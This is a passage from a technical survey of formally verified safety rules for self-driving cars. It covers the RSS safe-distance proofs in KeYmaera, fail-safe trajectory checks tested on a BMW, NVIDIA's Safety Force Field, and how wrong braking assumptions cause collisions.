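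The remaining task is to prove inequalities about real numbers. An algorithm can in principle decide any such inequality, but Strauss and Mitsch found that it would not finish in a reasonable time. They therefore supplied an intermediate result, which states that if the gap was safe for the full response time ρ, it is also safe when the formula uses the elapsed time t. The prover could then compare the formulas term by term.

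### From two cars to a motorway

Carnegie Mellon researchers had proved much the same two-car theorem six years before the first RSS paper. Loos, Platzer and Nistor (2011), in *Adaptive Cruise Control*, studied cars that all use the same kind of automatic speed control. In the notation used here, a car may accelerate freely if

x_r + v_r²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aρ²/2 + ρv_r) < x_f + v_f²/(2B).

Multiplying out the brackets gives exactly the safe distance from the 2018 RSS paper. With the sample values, the terms after x_r add up to 50 + 1.5 × 10.25 = 65.375 m, the same stopping distance as before. The invariant is also the same, except that Loos and colleagues don't allow the bumpers to touch. They call a car that satisfies it "safely behind" the one in front.

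The technical-report version of *Adaptive Cruise Control* describes the proof of this in KeYmaera. The proof splits one round into fifteen cases, according to whether the front car is braking, coasting or accelerating and what the ego vehicle is doing. The hardest case is the one in which the front car brakes while the ego vehicle accelerates. For that case the researchers too had to supply the inequality with t in place of ρ, after which KeYmaera completed most of the proof by itself.

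A two-car theorem doesn't cover a motorway, so they extended it in three stages.

The two-car theorem extends to any number of cars in one lane. Each car's controller reads only the position and speed of the car directly ahead, and it sets only its own car's acceleration. The proof that a car stays safely behind the one directly ahead therefore involves only those two cars, so the two-car theorem covers it. Each car must also be safely behind every car farther ahead, which follows from comparing stopping points along the lane. Suppose car 1 is safely behind car 2, and car 2 is safely behind car 3. Car 1, braking at b, stops short of the point where car 2 would stop by braking at B. Car 2 needs at least as much road to stop when it brakes at b, and even then it stops short of the point where car 3 would stop by braking at B. So car 1 is safely behind car 3.

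Reaction delays don't add up along the line, because each car keeps enough room to stop whatever its leader does.

A car that changes lanes disappears from one lane and appears in another. When car 2 leaves a lane, car 1 is then directly behind car 3, which the chain of comparisons has already shown to be safe. A car may enter a lane only if it will be safely behind the car ahead and the car following will be safely behind it.

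A car changing lanes appears in the new lane, occupies both lanes for a period, and then disappears from the old one. If every lane is safe at every stage, the whole motorway is safe, however many lanes it has.

Only the two-car theorem depends on the physics of driving. An engineer who designs a different speed control has to prove it safe for two cars, but the rest of the argument applies unchanged.

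The condition for appearing in a lane is weaker than it looks, however. At equal speeds of 20 m/s, it requires a gap of just over 25 m to the car behind, compared with the RSS safe distance of 40.375 m. The smaller gap is enough in the model because cars appear only at the start of a round, just before every controller makes a new decision, so the car behind brakes at once. If a car instead merges 26 m ahead and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², while the car behind holds its speed for half a second before braking at 4 m/s², the car behind hits it at about 8.5 m/s, or 31 km/h. Loos and colleagues say that all the sensors in their model update together, and they leave asynchronous sensors to future work. Until somebody proves that case, merging drivers should leave the full safe distance behind them.

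The model also leaves out steering. A car changing lanes has no sideways speed and occupies either one lane or two. Lanes are straight, sensor readings are exact, cars have zero length, and a chosen acceleration takes effect immediately. Car length is easy to add, but removing the other simplifications would require new proofs.

KeYmaera checked only the two-car theorem, although the paper's subtitle ends with "Now Formally Verified". It cannot handle an unlimited number of cars, so Loos and colleagues extended the theorem by hand, using formal rules. Renshaw, Loos and Platzer (2011), in *Distributed Theorem Proving for Distributed Hybrid Systems*, call this part a "fully manual paper-proof". They built a new prover, KeYmaeraD, which can handle statements about all the cars in a lane. It turns these statements into arithmetic about a few arbitrary cars and tries many lines of proof at once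 on several computers. They used it to produce the first machine-checked proof for a lane with any number of cars, including cars that merge and leave. This proof was simpler than the manual one, but it covers only one lane, so extending the result to several lanes still depended on the manual proof.

### How short the gap can be, and from proof to code

The safety proof would also work for a needlessly long safe distance, such as a kilometre, so Strauss and Mitsch also proved that the RSS distance is as short as it can be under its own assumptions. Their theorem says that if the gap is even slightly shorter than the safe distance, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. The proof uses the worst case, in which the ego vehicle accelerates for the full response time while the front car brakes, and then both brake to a stop. In the running example, this leads to a collision at about 2.8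 m/s if the gap is 1 m too short, and at about 0.9 m/s if it is 10 cm too short.

Strauss and Mitsch proved both theorems again for two cars approaching each other in one lane. Both cars must now brake, and the invariant is that both could stop before they meet. To simplify the formula, Strauss and Mitsch gave the two cars the same minimum braking, whereas RSS lets the car in its correct lane brake more gently.

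The computer-checked proofs do not cover the rules for sideways movement. A car moving forward must stop before it can reverse, so the single-lane proofs can treat each direction of travel separately. A car drifting left can start drifting right without stopping, which mixes cases that those proofs keep separate. The proofs therefore do not cover Lemma 5, the 2018 paper's theorem for roads with several lanes.

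The theorem permits a range of behaviour, but a working controller has to choose one action. Strauss and Mitsch get from that range to a single action in two steps.

The first step is *refinement*, a proof that a particular controller always stays within the permitted range. Whenever the gap is safe, the example controller chooses the greatest acceleration for the ego vehicle and the hardest braking for the front car. Both choices are within the permitted ranges, so the safety theorem also applies to this controller. An engineer must also decide what the controller does when the gap exactly equals the safe distance, and how long each round lasts. A cautious designer would brake at that distance and assume the longest round.

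The second step translates the controller into Python. A fixed rule translates each part of the program: assignments stay assignments, choices become "if" statements, and loops become "while" loops. Strauss and Mitsch show that the Python program can reach only states that the original could reach. They prove this by induction on the structure of the program, starting from single assignments and working up to whole loops. So if the model is safe, the code is too, and a crash when the code runs reveals a mistake in the model.

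The proof that the translation is correct was done on paper and treats a computer's numbers as exact. Python rounds its numbers, with an error of less than a hundred-trillionth of a metre for a gap of 40 m. The error is too small to matter physically, but it could make a comparison at the exact boundary give the wrong result, so strictly speaking the theorem would no longer apply. Strauss and Mitsch suggest calculating with small intervals that are certain to contain the true value. The Python code runs simulations, so using the method in a car would also require a proof for the car's own programming language and hardware.

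Tests are still useful when a refinement proof fails. In one simulation, Strauss and Mitsch gave the rear car a faulty controller that kept accelerating for one round after it should have braked. The rear car hit the front car, and a check derived from the formal model identified the round in which the controller broke the rule.

### When cars act on old information

These models assume that each car decides using the exact current position and speed of the car ahead. In *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018) formalized RSS without this assumption. They gave each pair of cars a delay that can change over time but never exceeds ρ, so a car calculates the safe distance using the other car's position a moment earlier.

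The response time in RSS doesn't cover this delay. It starts when the gap becomes dangerous, and Roohi and colleagues point out that the RSS paper assumes the car detects the danger immediately. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, 40.375 m apart, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the ego vehicle's information is half a second old, it still registers a safe gap for half a second and may keep accelerating. It then has another half-second to respond. By the time it brakes, it is travelling at 22 m/s, and it hits the stationary front car at about 11 m/s (41 km/h).

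Roohi and colleagues say it isn't clear to them how to repair the rules. For two cars in one lane, including both delays in the response time ρ works, as it did for the delay between two checks. A response time of one second raises the safe distance in this example to 56.5 m. This repair assumes that all the information is equally old. If the ego vehicle combined a current position for the front car with a half-second-old position for itself, it would overestimate the gap by 10 m.

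Delays also affect blame, which in RSS depends on the moment when the situation became dangerous. If two cars have different delays, one may record that the danger began at 12.1 seconds and the other at 12.4, so their deadlines for braking differ too.

A car may even crash without ever recording a dangerous situation. Suppose that the front car is 2 m ahead and pulling away at 35 m/s, which is safe for an ego vehicle travelling at 20 m/s. The front car then hits a barrier and stops instantly. The ego vehicle strikes it a tenth of a second later, while its half-second-old information still shows a safe gap. Under the definition Roohi and colleagues use, a car is responsible only if it recorded a dangerous situation and then broke the rules, so the ego vehicle is not responsible here. They leave open whether every accident has at least one responsible party once delays are included.

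They do state one theorem, that nobody who follows the rules is ever responsible for an accident. This follows from the definition of being responsible, which is having broken a rule, so it would be true even if the rules were useless. The substantial claims are that the rules prevent collisions when everybody follows them and that somebody is responsible whenever a collision happens.

Writing the rules formally also revealed problems in the 2017 text. Read literally, the proper response never lets a rear car that has stopped in a dangerous situation move forward again. It lets a stopped front car drive off but never slow down again. Roohi and colleagues removed both restrictions. They also removed a limit on the rear car's acceleration at the last moment when the gap is still safe, because the driver cannot yet know that danger is about to begin.

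Roohi and colleagues set out five problems as a challenge to the developers of automatic verification tools, but did not prove their own version by machine. Two of the problems are about safety, with and without errors in the measured positions, two are about whether cars can follow the rules, and the fifth is about responsibility. None of the nine tools they examined in 2018 could even express the problems, and none supported delays.

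### Deriving rules for harder manoeuvres

A car following another has one simple response, braking. At a junction, braking may leave the car in the path of another, so the engineer must first determine when braking is safe. In *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving*, Haydon, Bondu and colleagues (2023) developed a method that derives this condition automatically.

Computer-checked proofs split the claim that driving is safe into two parts. The first is a lemma that no collision occurs if all vehicles comply with the rules. The second is the assumption that they do comply. Mathematicians need to prove only the lemma, which doesn't involve the sensors or software inside any vehicle. Engineers and lawmakers have to secure compliance by other means, such as traffic law or software that overrides an unsafe planner.

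Each rule consists of a condition, such as a safe gap, and a response, such as braking. Haydon and colleagues write the lemma for such a rule as

{A} α {B} : S.

This means that if condition A is true when the car begins response α, the response will finish, with B true at the end and S true throughout. Here S is "no collision", and B can state a goal, such as having stopped on the hard shoulder. The notation extends a logic that computer scientists have long used for ordinary programs.

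Its main advantage is that short proofs combine into long ones. If α takes the car from A to B, and β takes it from B to C, then α followed by β takes it from A to C. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s has to move onto the hard shoulder and stop before a parked lorry. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 m, so the lorry must be at least 50 m away when the braking starts. If the lane change takes three seconds at constant speed, it uses another 60 m, so the lorry must be at least 110 m away when the manoeuvre starts. An earlier study by the same group worked backward in this way to derive rules for pulling over in traffic.

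In the junction example, the ego vehicle is turning right across the path of an oncoming car, in a country that drives on the left. Both have a green light. The ego vehicle's response is to stop as quickly as possible. The two paths overlap in a *collision zone*. In the model, a collision is any moment when both vehicles are inside this zone. The oncoming car may accelerate, coast or brake until it sees the ego vehicle in the zone. After its response time, it must brake.

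Haydon and colleagues describe each vehicle with three small diagrams, one each for position, speed and response timer. A program combines the six diagrams into a single diagram of every possible sequence of events. It marks as forbidden every state in which both vehicles are in the zone. It then works backwards, finding a condition for each state that guarantees the condition required in the next. The result is an invariant whose required property changes from state to state. Because the diagram has no loops, the calculation reaches the starting state, whose condition is the new rule.

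One case can be worked out by hand, using the constants from the study's simulations: a response time of 0.3 s, braking at 5 m/s² and acceleration of up to 2 m/s². If both vehicles are travelling at 12 m/s, the ego vehicle needs 18 m to stop, so stopping is always safe when the zone is farther away than that. If the zone is only 10 m away, the ego vehicle enters it after about 0.9 s. In the worst case, the oncoming car accelerates until then and for another 0.3 s before braking, and it needs 36.8 m to stop from its starting position. Stopping is therefore certainly safe if the oncoming car starts farther than that from the zone. If it starts closer, the answer depends on whether one vehicle can clear the zone before the other arrives, and the program checks those cases too.

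The calculation took a couple of minutes and needed a few simple hints from the user. Haydon and colleagues then compared the derived condition with 23,328 simulations, made up of 2,916 starting situations with eight behaviours of the oncoming car in each:

| | No collision in any of the eight runs | At least one collision |
|---|---|---|
| Condition satisfied | 2,296 | 0 |
| Condition not satisfied | 62 | 558 |

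The condition therefore missed no dangerous situation and raised 62 possible false alarms. Some of these might be real dangers, since a behaviour outside the eight tested could have caused a crash. In some of the dangerous situations, only a few of the eight behaviours led to a collision, so a tester could easily have missed the danger. The proof covers every behaviour between the two extremes at once. But the simulator used the same simplified vehicles as the proof, so their agreement is weak evidence about real junctions.

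The derived condition also applies only to stopping. Accelerating out of the junction may be safe where stopping isn't, but it would need its own condition. Haydon and colleagues cite a report that a car in the CARLA driving simulator behaved dangerously at a junction while a library of RSS rules was supervising it. They attribute this to the library using essentially the car-following rule, whose proof doesn't apply at the junction.

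Their program relies on the general-purpose tools Z3, which checks logical formulas, and Mathematica, which solves the equations of motion, and on about a thousand lines of the group's own code. Unlike a proof assistant, it does not recheck each step of the derivation, so a mistake in the tools or the code could produce a wrong condition.

### What a machine check can and cannot add

A machine-checked theorem depends only on its stated assumptions and the correctness of the prover. This is valuable because a published formula can contain an error. The safe-distance formula in Strauss and Mitsch's paper has a/2 where it should have aρ²/2. For a response time ρ of 2 s and an acceleration a of 2 m/s², the printed term allows for 1 m, but accelerating can add 4 m to the distance the car travels. With the printed term, the theorem would be false for any response time longer than one second, so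 KeYmaera X must have checked the correct formula. An engineer should therefore copy the formula from the proof file.

Someone still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what people want from a safe car. Hasuo requires each RSS rule to prevent collisions and to respect the five common-sense principles. In the car-following case, he argues only informally that the rule respects these principles, because principles such as "don't cut in recklessly" have no exact definition. A prover can check only exact statements, so someone must first make the difficult decision about what counts as reckless.

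A prover also cannot check whether the assumptions are true. Strauss and Mitsch leave out tyre friction because it would make the equations of motion much harder to handle. Suppose that on a wet road the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 m/s² instead of the assumed 4, while the front car can still brake at 8. Starting from the safe distance of 40.375 m, the ego vehicle in the worst case hits the front car at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. Checking the assumed 4 m/s² requires measuring real brakes on real roads.

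## Safety checks that run while the car drives

The proofs show that an action is safe if it passes a certain test. To use them, the car has to run this test while driving, in every *planning cycle*, the fraction of a second in which its software makes a new plan from the latest sensor data. Engineers call this *online verification*. RSS suits online verification because the condition in each rule depends only on present positions and speeds, as Hasuo requires, so the car can evaluate it immediately.

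RSS uses fixed formulas for safe distances. A computer can instead calculate every place that other road users could reach in the next few seconds, given the street and traffic around the car, and then look for an escape route that avoids all those places. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* describes such a method, which Pek and Althoff developed at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and tested on a BMW. They also published the approach in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2020, with Stefanie Manzinger and Markus Koschi. Tech Briefs reports that the tests for that article were simulations that used traffic data recorded on drives through Munich.

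### Where other road users could legally go

An ordinary planner predicts what each road user will most likely do and plans a comfortable *trajectory* (a path with a speed at every point) around those predictions. If another driver does something less likely, the trajectory may lead to a crash. Pek and Althoff therefore add a second prediction, which covers everything each road user could do without breaking traffic law or exceeding set limits on speed and acceleration. For each moment, it gives the area the road user might occupy, called its *legal reachable set*. The prediction can also adapt when a particular road user misbehaves.

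These areas grow quickly. In the test drives, Pek and Althoff limited the acceleration of other vehicles to 5 m/s². If the same limit applies to braking, a car travelling at 5 m/s could be anywhere within a stretch of 1.25 m after half a second, 5 m after one second and 10.6 m after a second and a half. A plan lasting several seconds will often cross one of these areas, so a car that accepted only plans that avoid them all would often have no plan to follow.

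The car accepts only the first part of a plan and has an escape ready from the point where that part ends. Pek and Althoff call the escape a *fail-safe trajectory*. It must avoid all the legal reachable sets, and it must end in a state from which the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. Without this second condition, a five-second escape could end just before a crash in the sixth second.

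Under a recursive definition of safety with no time limit, a state is safe if a collision-free trajectory leads from it to another safe state. Finding every such state would take too long, so the car's computer accepts a state if the car is far enough behind the vehicle ahead either to brake or to swerve into the next lane. This shortcut rejects some safe states. In *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification*, Pek (2020) measured the loss in one urban scenario by comparing the accepted states with a set certain to contain all the safe ones. The boundaries of the two sets were never more than 3.1 m apart, less than the length of a typical car.

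Swerving can need much less road than braking, as with the lorry on the motorway. With the limits from the test drives, a car at 13.9 m/s (50 km/h) needs about 28 m to stop before a stationary obstacle but only about 17 m to move into the next lane. The 17 m is only the distance the car travels while moving across, so the planner still has to find a complete trajectory that straightens the car out and avoids everyone in that lane.

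In a simulation by Pek, a car was travelling at 20 m/s when another, travelling at 13.5 m/s, cut in 15 m ahead and braked hard. The first car had 0.15 seconds to begin an evasive manoeuvre, and it avoided the collision by swerving left. When an obstacle blocked the left lane, the car could escape only onto the hard shoulder. Pek recommends allowing autonomous vehicles to use the shoulder in such emergencies, which would require lawmakers to change the traffic rules.

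To find an escape in time, the computer first checks whether braking alone is enough, since passengers tend to prefer it to swerving. If not, it tries a swerve. It plans the movement along the road first, then the sideways movement, and treats each as a *convex* optimisation problem. In such a problem, a solution that no small change can improve is the best one overall, so the solver can't stop at a worse one.

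### The induction over planning cycles

A trajectory is *verified* if it consists of the safe first part of a plan followed by a fail-safe trajectory. The invariant is that the car always has a verified trajectory to follow.

- *Base case.* The car is standing still. If its first plan fails the test, it stays where it is, and staying there is its fail-safe trajectory.
- *Inductive step.* Suppose the car is following a verified trajectory in cycle k. Meanwhile, the computer tests the next plan. If the plan passes, the new verified trajectory replaces the old one. If it fails, the car continues along the old one, including its escape. In both cases the car has a verified trajectory in cycle k + 1.

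The escape maneuver planned in the previous cycle is still valid because it avoids every place that other road users could legally reach, which covers any legal move they have made since. It may not avoid a road user whom the sensors missed, so the proof depends on the car detecting everyone who comes into view.

The inductive step doesn't depend on why a plan failed. There may be no escape, the solver may have missed one, or the calculation may have run out of time. In each case, the car can use the escape it has already found.

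### One rejected command

Suppose a car is travelling at 10 m/s towards a parked car 20 m ahead, and a faulty planner keeps proposing to continue at that speed. With a delay of 0.3 s and braking at 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 15.5 m to stop. The computer checks a new plan every quarter of a second:

| Time (s) | Distance to the parked car (m) | How long the plan is safe (s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
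| 0 | 20 | 0.45 | Accept the first 0.45 s, followed by braking |
| 0.25 | 17.5 | 0.2 | Accept the first 0.2 s, followed by braking |
| 0.5 | 15 | 0 | Reject the plan and continue the stored escape |

At the third check, the command to continue at 10 m/s does not reach the engine or brakes. The controller is already following the braking trajectory that was stored a quarter of a second earlier and began at 0.45 s. The ego vehicle stops just as it reaches the parked car. A real system would treat the obstacle as slightly larger than it is, to leave some space. If the parked car drove off while the ego vehicle was braking, the next plan could pass the test and the ego vehicle would return to normal driving.

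Pek and Althoff wrote a deliberately bad planner that aimed for random speeds and weaved from side to side, and they put a foam car in the test car's lane. The test car accelerated to about 10 m/s without reacting to the obstacle. After seven seconds, it switched to the fail-safe trajectory and stopped directly in front of the foam car.

### What the test drives found

That drive was one of 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series at speeds of up to 15 m/s. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder with a sideways acceleration of up to 4.1 m/s². In a third, Pek and Althoff timed a pedestrian's entry into the lane so that only swerving would help, and the BMW changed lanes with an acceleration of up to 4.8 m/s². Verification took 13 milliseconds in the first of these experiments, 26 in the second and 23 in the third.

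The car avoided a collision in all 127 experiments. These results support the claim that a real car can follow the calculated escapes and that the computer can find them in time. They are a poor measure of crash rates because the other road users were foam dummies or simulated.

Pek and Althoff also studied how often the check would intervene in ordinary traffic. A person drove a 17 km route between Unterschleißheim and Munich four times on a March afternoon in 2019, at about 23 minutes per trip. Afterwards, the computer tested the driver's recorded commands as though a planner had proposed them. In the drive with the most interventions, it rejected 101 of 6,157 commands, or 1.64%. Pek and Althoff examined each case:

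| Reason for rejection | Number | Was it justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| Very uncertain measurements | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Prediction ignored right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing escape | 14 | No |
| Vehicle ahead left the mapped road | 7 | No |

With more than four checks a second, an intervention rate of 1.64% means an average of one rejection about every 14 seconds. Many of the 101 rejections came in quick succession, so a passenger would have noticed far fewer events. In the longest unjustified series of rejections, the car would have followed its escape for 1.75 seconds and slowed by 30%.

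The largest group of false alarms occurred because the computer had no right-of-way rules, so it predicted that oncoming cars would turn across the ego vehicle's path when they had to give way. These false alarms are also the hardest to remove without a trade-off. Adding right-of-way rules would eliminate them, but the car would then rely on oncoming drivers to obey those rules.

Together, the prediction and the search for an escape took an average of 36 milliseconds in this traffic. Some cycles can take longer, since a busy junction has more road users to predict than an empty street. To allow for this, the method in Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* starts with a coarse, cautious calculation that finishes quickly, then refines it for as long as time allows. The refinement may show that a plan first rejected is safe.

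### NVIDIA's Safety Force Field

NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for autonomous vehicles, bases its check on what all road users would do in an emergency. *An Introduction to the Safety Force Field* (Nistér, Lee et al., 2019) gives every road user a *safety procedure*, which for a car usually means braking firmly to a stop while following the lane. Each road user must carry out its procedure, or do something at least as good, before a collision becomes unavoidable.

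To define "too late", Nistér and colleagues calculate a *claimed set* for each road user. It contains all the places that the road user might occupy, moment by moment, if it brakes at least as hard as the safety procedure demands and no harder than is physically possible. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s and these two limits are 4 and 8 m/s². Its claimed set ends somewhere between 25 and 50 m ahead. What happens to this range over the next second depends on the driver:

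| Action during the next second | Possible stopping points, measured from the start (m) |
|---|---|
| Brake at 8 m/s² | 25 to 34 |
| Brake at 4 m/s² | 34 to 50 |
| Hold speed | 45 to 70 |

Holding speed extends the range, whereas braking within the limits keeps it inside the original one. The proof of safety relies on this property. Vehicles don't collide as long as their claimed sets don't overlap, so the proof has to show that an overlap can't begin. Suppose that everybody obeys the rule and two claimed sets begin to overlap. Both road users must have started their safety procedures before that moment, and neither claimed set has grown since, so the overlap could not have begun.

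The car in front has no need to brake for the one behind, since braking would make matters worse. Nistér and colleagues derive such differences from a *safety potential*, a number φ for each pair of road users that is zero when their claimed sets are apart and positive when they overlap. Its rate of change is a sum of two terms:

dφ/dt = (change due to the ego vehicle's motion) + (change due to the other's motion).

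Each road user must keep its own term at least as low as its safety procedure would. The safety procedure never makes the term positive, so if both comply, φ cannot rise from zero. The ego vehicle can check its own term without knowing what the other driver will do.

With several vehicles nearby, the computer forms one constraint for each. It can display each constraint as a grid, with steering choices along one side and braking or acceleration along the other, and mark the permitted actions. The ego vehicle may take any action that is marked on every grid. At least one such action always exists, because the safety procedure satisfies every constraint. If one car crowds the ego vehicle from the left, the ego vehicle may swerve right. If cars crowd it from both sides, its only option may be to brake hard and follow the road.

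The claimed sets cover movement along and across the road together, so the check can allow a car to edge diagonally into a slow, crowded lane. Without this manoeuvre, a car might wait a very long time to change lanes in a traffic jam. Nistér and colleagues argue that a method with two separate distances, at least one of which must be safe, would forbid the manoeuvre.

The published constraints do not include a response time. Nistér and colleagues leave it to each manufacturer to add a margin for its system's delay. For one car following another at 20 m/s, the claimed sets touch at a gap of 25 m, below the RSS safe distance of 40.375 m.

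Under the theorem, a car that obeys the constraints never adds to the danger, and if everybody obeys them, nobody collides. Ng adds in *DRIVE Labs* that the sensors and controls must also work within their design margins. The guarantee against collisions is similar to Lemma 5 in RSS, and neither holds if a single driver ignores the rules.

Mobileye saw more than a likeness. Mobileye's *Innovation Requires Originality* accuses NVIDIA of imitating RSS after withdrawing from a proposed partnership. The two schemes do share a good deal, down to the sentence "Right of way is given, not taken", but NVIDIA's introduction refers to a mathematical paper of its own dated 2017, the year in which Mobileye published RSS. The differences in method are clearer side by side:

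| | RSS | Fail-safe trajectories | Safety Force Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | The distance is safe, or a proper response that began in time is under way | The car has a verified trajectory | Claimed sets do not overlap |
| Fallback | Brake, or stop moving sideways | A new braking or swerving trajectory for each situation | The safety procedure, or anything at least as good |
| Assumptions about others | They keep to stated limits and make their own proper responses | They may do anything legal within stated limits | They carry out their safety procedures or do at least as well |
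| Several vehicles | One constraint for each, with ranges that always overlap | One escape that avoids all their reachable sets | One constraint for each, all of which the safety procedure satisfies |

Pek and Althoff claim that their method has an advantage over RSS because real drivers may not follow the common-sense rules that RSS assumes. Their method assumes that drivers follow traffic law, so its guarantee is also conditional, but it allows for more behaviour. For example, the reachable set includes the behaviour of a driver who legally holds a steady speed when braking would help, though that driver may be breaking the rules of the Safety Force Field.

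A fail-safe planner searches for a single trajectory that stays clear of all the reachable sets at once, so it also avoids the mistake in the earlier example of the ladder and the van. In that example, it would find no such trajectory and would reject the plan.

### A check around a learned planner

Many planners now include a neural network trained on examples or by trial and error. Like the central theorem of the 2017 RSS paper, the induction over planning cycles holds whatever the planner proposes. It needs only a checker between the planner and the controls, and a fallback that works without the planner.

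Pek tested this with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and learns from a numerical reward. The program drove a simulated car on a circular three-lane motorway with about 50 other vehicles. Every 3.5 seconds it chose to keep its lane, move left or move right. The closer the car was to its desired speed, the higher the reward. The check removed any choice whose trajectory would leave the set of safe states.

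In ten simulations of about 500 seconds each, the program caused no collisions with the check switched on, but crashed in nine of the ten with it off, after 30 to 412 seconds. Its average speed with the check was 17.3 m/s, 11% below the desired 19.5 m/s, though slow traffic would have caused some of that difference even without the check.

This is good evidence that the check can make an unsafe planner safe in a simulator, but it overstates how much the check would help a better planner. The planner was rewarded only for speed. Pek notes that it did not have to learn to avoid collisions because the check did that for it, and a planner trained this way is likely to crash once the check is removed. An engineer deciding whether to add a check would want to see it tested on a planner that had learned to avoid crashes by itself. With that planner, the check would probably reduce collisions by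 less, and perhaps intervene less often.

Safety checks are harder to add to *end-to-end* planners, which convert sensor data directly into steering and braking commands. The check needs a list of nearby objects and an intended trajectory, and Pek points out that engineers cannot extract either from such a planner. Engineers can get the list from a separate perception system. For the trajectory, they could use the method of the Munich study, which treated the driver's current command as the plan. The proof then relies on the perception system, so engineers must understand how that system works, even if they don't understand the planner.

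The Safety Force Field is also meant to supervise another driving system or a human driver. According to Ng, if it finds a command unsafe, it chooses the combination of braking and steering that least disrupts the original command while being at least as safe as the safety procedure. It doesn't wait for a new plan or follow a stored trajectory. When the faulty planner approaches the parked car, the Safety Force Field could steer onto a free shoulder instead of braking to a stop.

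The search requires predicting every safety procedure until all road users have stopped. This is possible because each procedure must stop its road user in finite time, according to Criticality Metrics' *Safety Potential (SP)*, a reference page on measures of danger in traffic.

### What still has to be correct

With the planner's mistakes contained, safety depends on the checker, its inputs and the actuators that brake and steer.

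The checker is much smaller than a learned planner, but it can still contain errors. In the Munich study, its solver failed 14 times to find an escape that existed, perhaps because of rounding errors or a fault in converting code between programming languages. Those failures were on the safe side, but accepting a trajectory through an occupied area would break the induction. Engineers can reduce this risk by having a second, simpler program test each trajectory the solver returns, since testing a trajectory is far easier than finding one. The method also has to run on suitable hardware. Pek's prototype used Python and C++ on a desktop processor, and his thesis lists a version that meets ASIL-D, the strictest safety level for car electronics, as future work.

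The inputs include measurements and assumed limits. Nistér and colleagues handle uncertain measurements by calculating with the worst value in the likely range, such as the shortest distance. For outright errors, they suggest running the check on three separate perception systems and allowing only actions that a majority permit. Neither method corrects a wrong assumption. In the BMW tests, the computer calculated the area pedestrians could reach using an assumed maximum speed of 2 m/s. The child in the earlier example, running at 2.8 m/s, could therefore leave that area.

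The actuators have to carry out the escape as calculated. In the parked-car example, if the brakes provide 3 m/s² instead of 4 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 19.7 m to stop instead of 15.5 m and hits the parked car at 5 m/s. Pek and Althoff propose covering small deviations by enlarging the obstacles or by checking every position the car might reach while following the trajectory, but a hydraulic failure would cause a deviation too large for either method.

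### Use in vehicles

Mobileye says RSS is a working part of its technology. Its website lists a paper on a C++ library for RSS and reports that the China ITS Industry Alliance, a standards body, has approved a standard that uses RSS to define minimum safe distances, dangerous situations and proper responses. A library lets others inspect and reuse the rules, and a standard shows that outsiders find them useful, but neither measures how well a car with RSS performs on the road. Haydon and colleagues traced a simulated crash risk at a junction to an RSS library, which shows that a correct rule can fail if a car applies it in the wrong place.

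CNA (2026) reports that Mobileye plans to launch its own robotaxi service in a major US city in 2027 with about 100 vehicles, and hopes to have about 17,000 within the following five years. The service will use Mobileye Drive, the self-driving system that Mobileye also supplies to other companies. The ride-hailing company Lyft had earlier announced plans for driverless taxis using Mobileye's technology in Dallas as early as 2026. These business plans provide no evidence about the safety check.

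Public material on the other two methods mostly concerns development. NVIDIA's *Safety Force Field Sample*, a demonstration program in a software kit for car makers, corrects unsafe steering and acceleration commands, but NVIDIA marks that release of the kit for test and development only. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes its researchers' work with Ford on online verification, and BMW supported the experiments with the 7 Series. The car makers' involvement in this research doesn't establish that cars on sale use the method.

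Once Mobileye's robotaxis carry passengers, their crash rate will reflect the whole vehicle, including its sensors and planner. To judge the safety check by itself, outsiders would need a record of how often it overruled the planner, how often it did so needlessly, and what happened in the crashes it failed to prevent.

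## Assumptions about braking, grip and other drivers

The proofs and safety checks all use numbers that somebody has to choose. The most important in the two-car formula are the ego vehicle's minimum braking, b, and the front car's maximum braking, B. Both change with the tyres, brakes, road surface and weather.

### What a wrong number costs

In the running example, the cars start 40.375 m apart at 20 m/s. When its response time ends, the ego vehicle is travelling at 21 m/s and has 40.375 + 25 − 10.25 = 55.125 m left to stop, which is exactly the distance it needs when braking at 4 m/s².

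Suppose its brakes achieve only 3 m/s². Its speed v on reaching the stopped front car is given by

v² = 21² − 2 × 3 × 55.125 = 110.25,

so it hits the front car at 10.5 m/s, as in the earlier wet-road example. The proof assumed that the ego vehicle's braking would be at least b, and that inequality fails because 3 is less than 4.

Now suppose that the ego vehicle's brakes work as assumed but the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. It stops after 20 m instead of 25, which leaves the ego vehicle 50.125 m, and

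v² = 21² − 2 × 4 × 50.125 = 40.

The impact speed is about 6.3 m/s (23 km/h). Here the front car brakes harder than B, which violates the inequality for its braking.

| Error | Gap needed (m) | Shortfall (m) | Impact speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² instead of 4 | 58.75 | 18.375 | 10.5 |
| Front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45.375 | 5 | 6.3 |
| Both | 63.75 | 23.375 | 11.8 |

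The invariant from the computer-checked proof explains the shortfalls. The distance between the two stopping points changes at the rate v_f(1 + a_f/B) − v_r(1 + a_r/b). With a_r = −3 and b = 4, the second bracket is 1/4 instead of zero, so the ego vehicle loses 25 cm of margin for every metre it travels while braking, or 18.375 m over the 73.5 m it would need to stop. With a_f = −10 and B = 8, the first bracket is −1/4, so the margin shrinks by 5 m over the front car's 20 m of braking.

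Even a small error in b removes the theorem's guarantee of no contact. If the true braking is b′, the impact speed in this example is 21√(1 − b′/b), so a shortfall of 1% produces a minor collision at 2.1 m/s.

A fleet could also drive a long way with the wrong value of b before a crash revealed it. If the brakes achieve only 3 m/s², the ego vehicle still avoids the collision unless the front car brakes harder than about 4.6 m/s², which is much harder than drivers usually brake in traffic.

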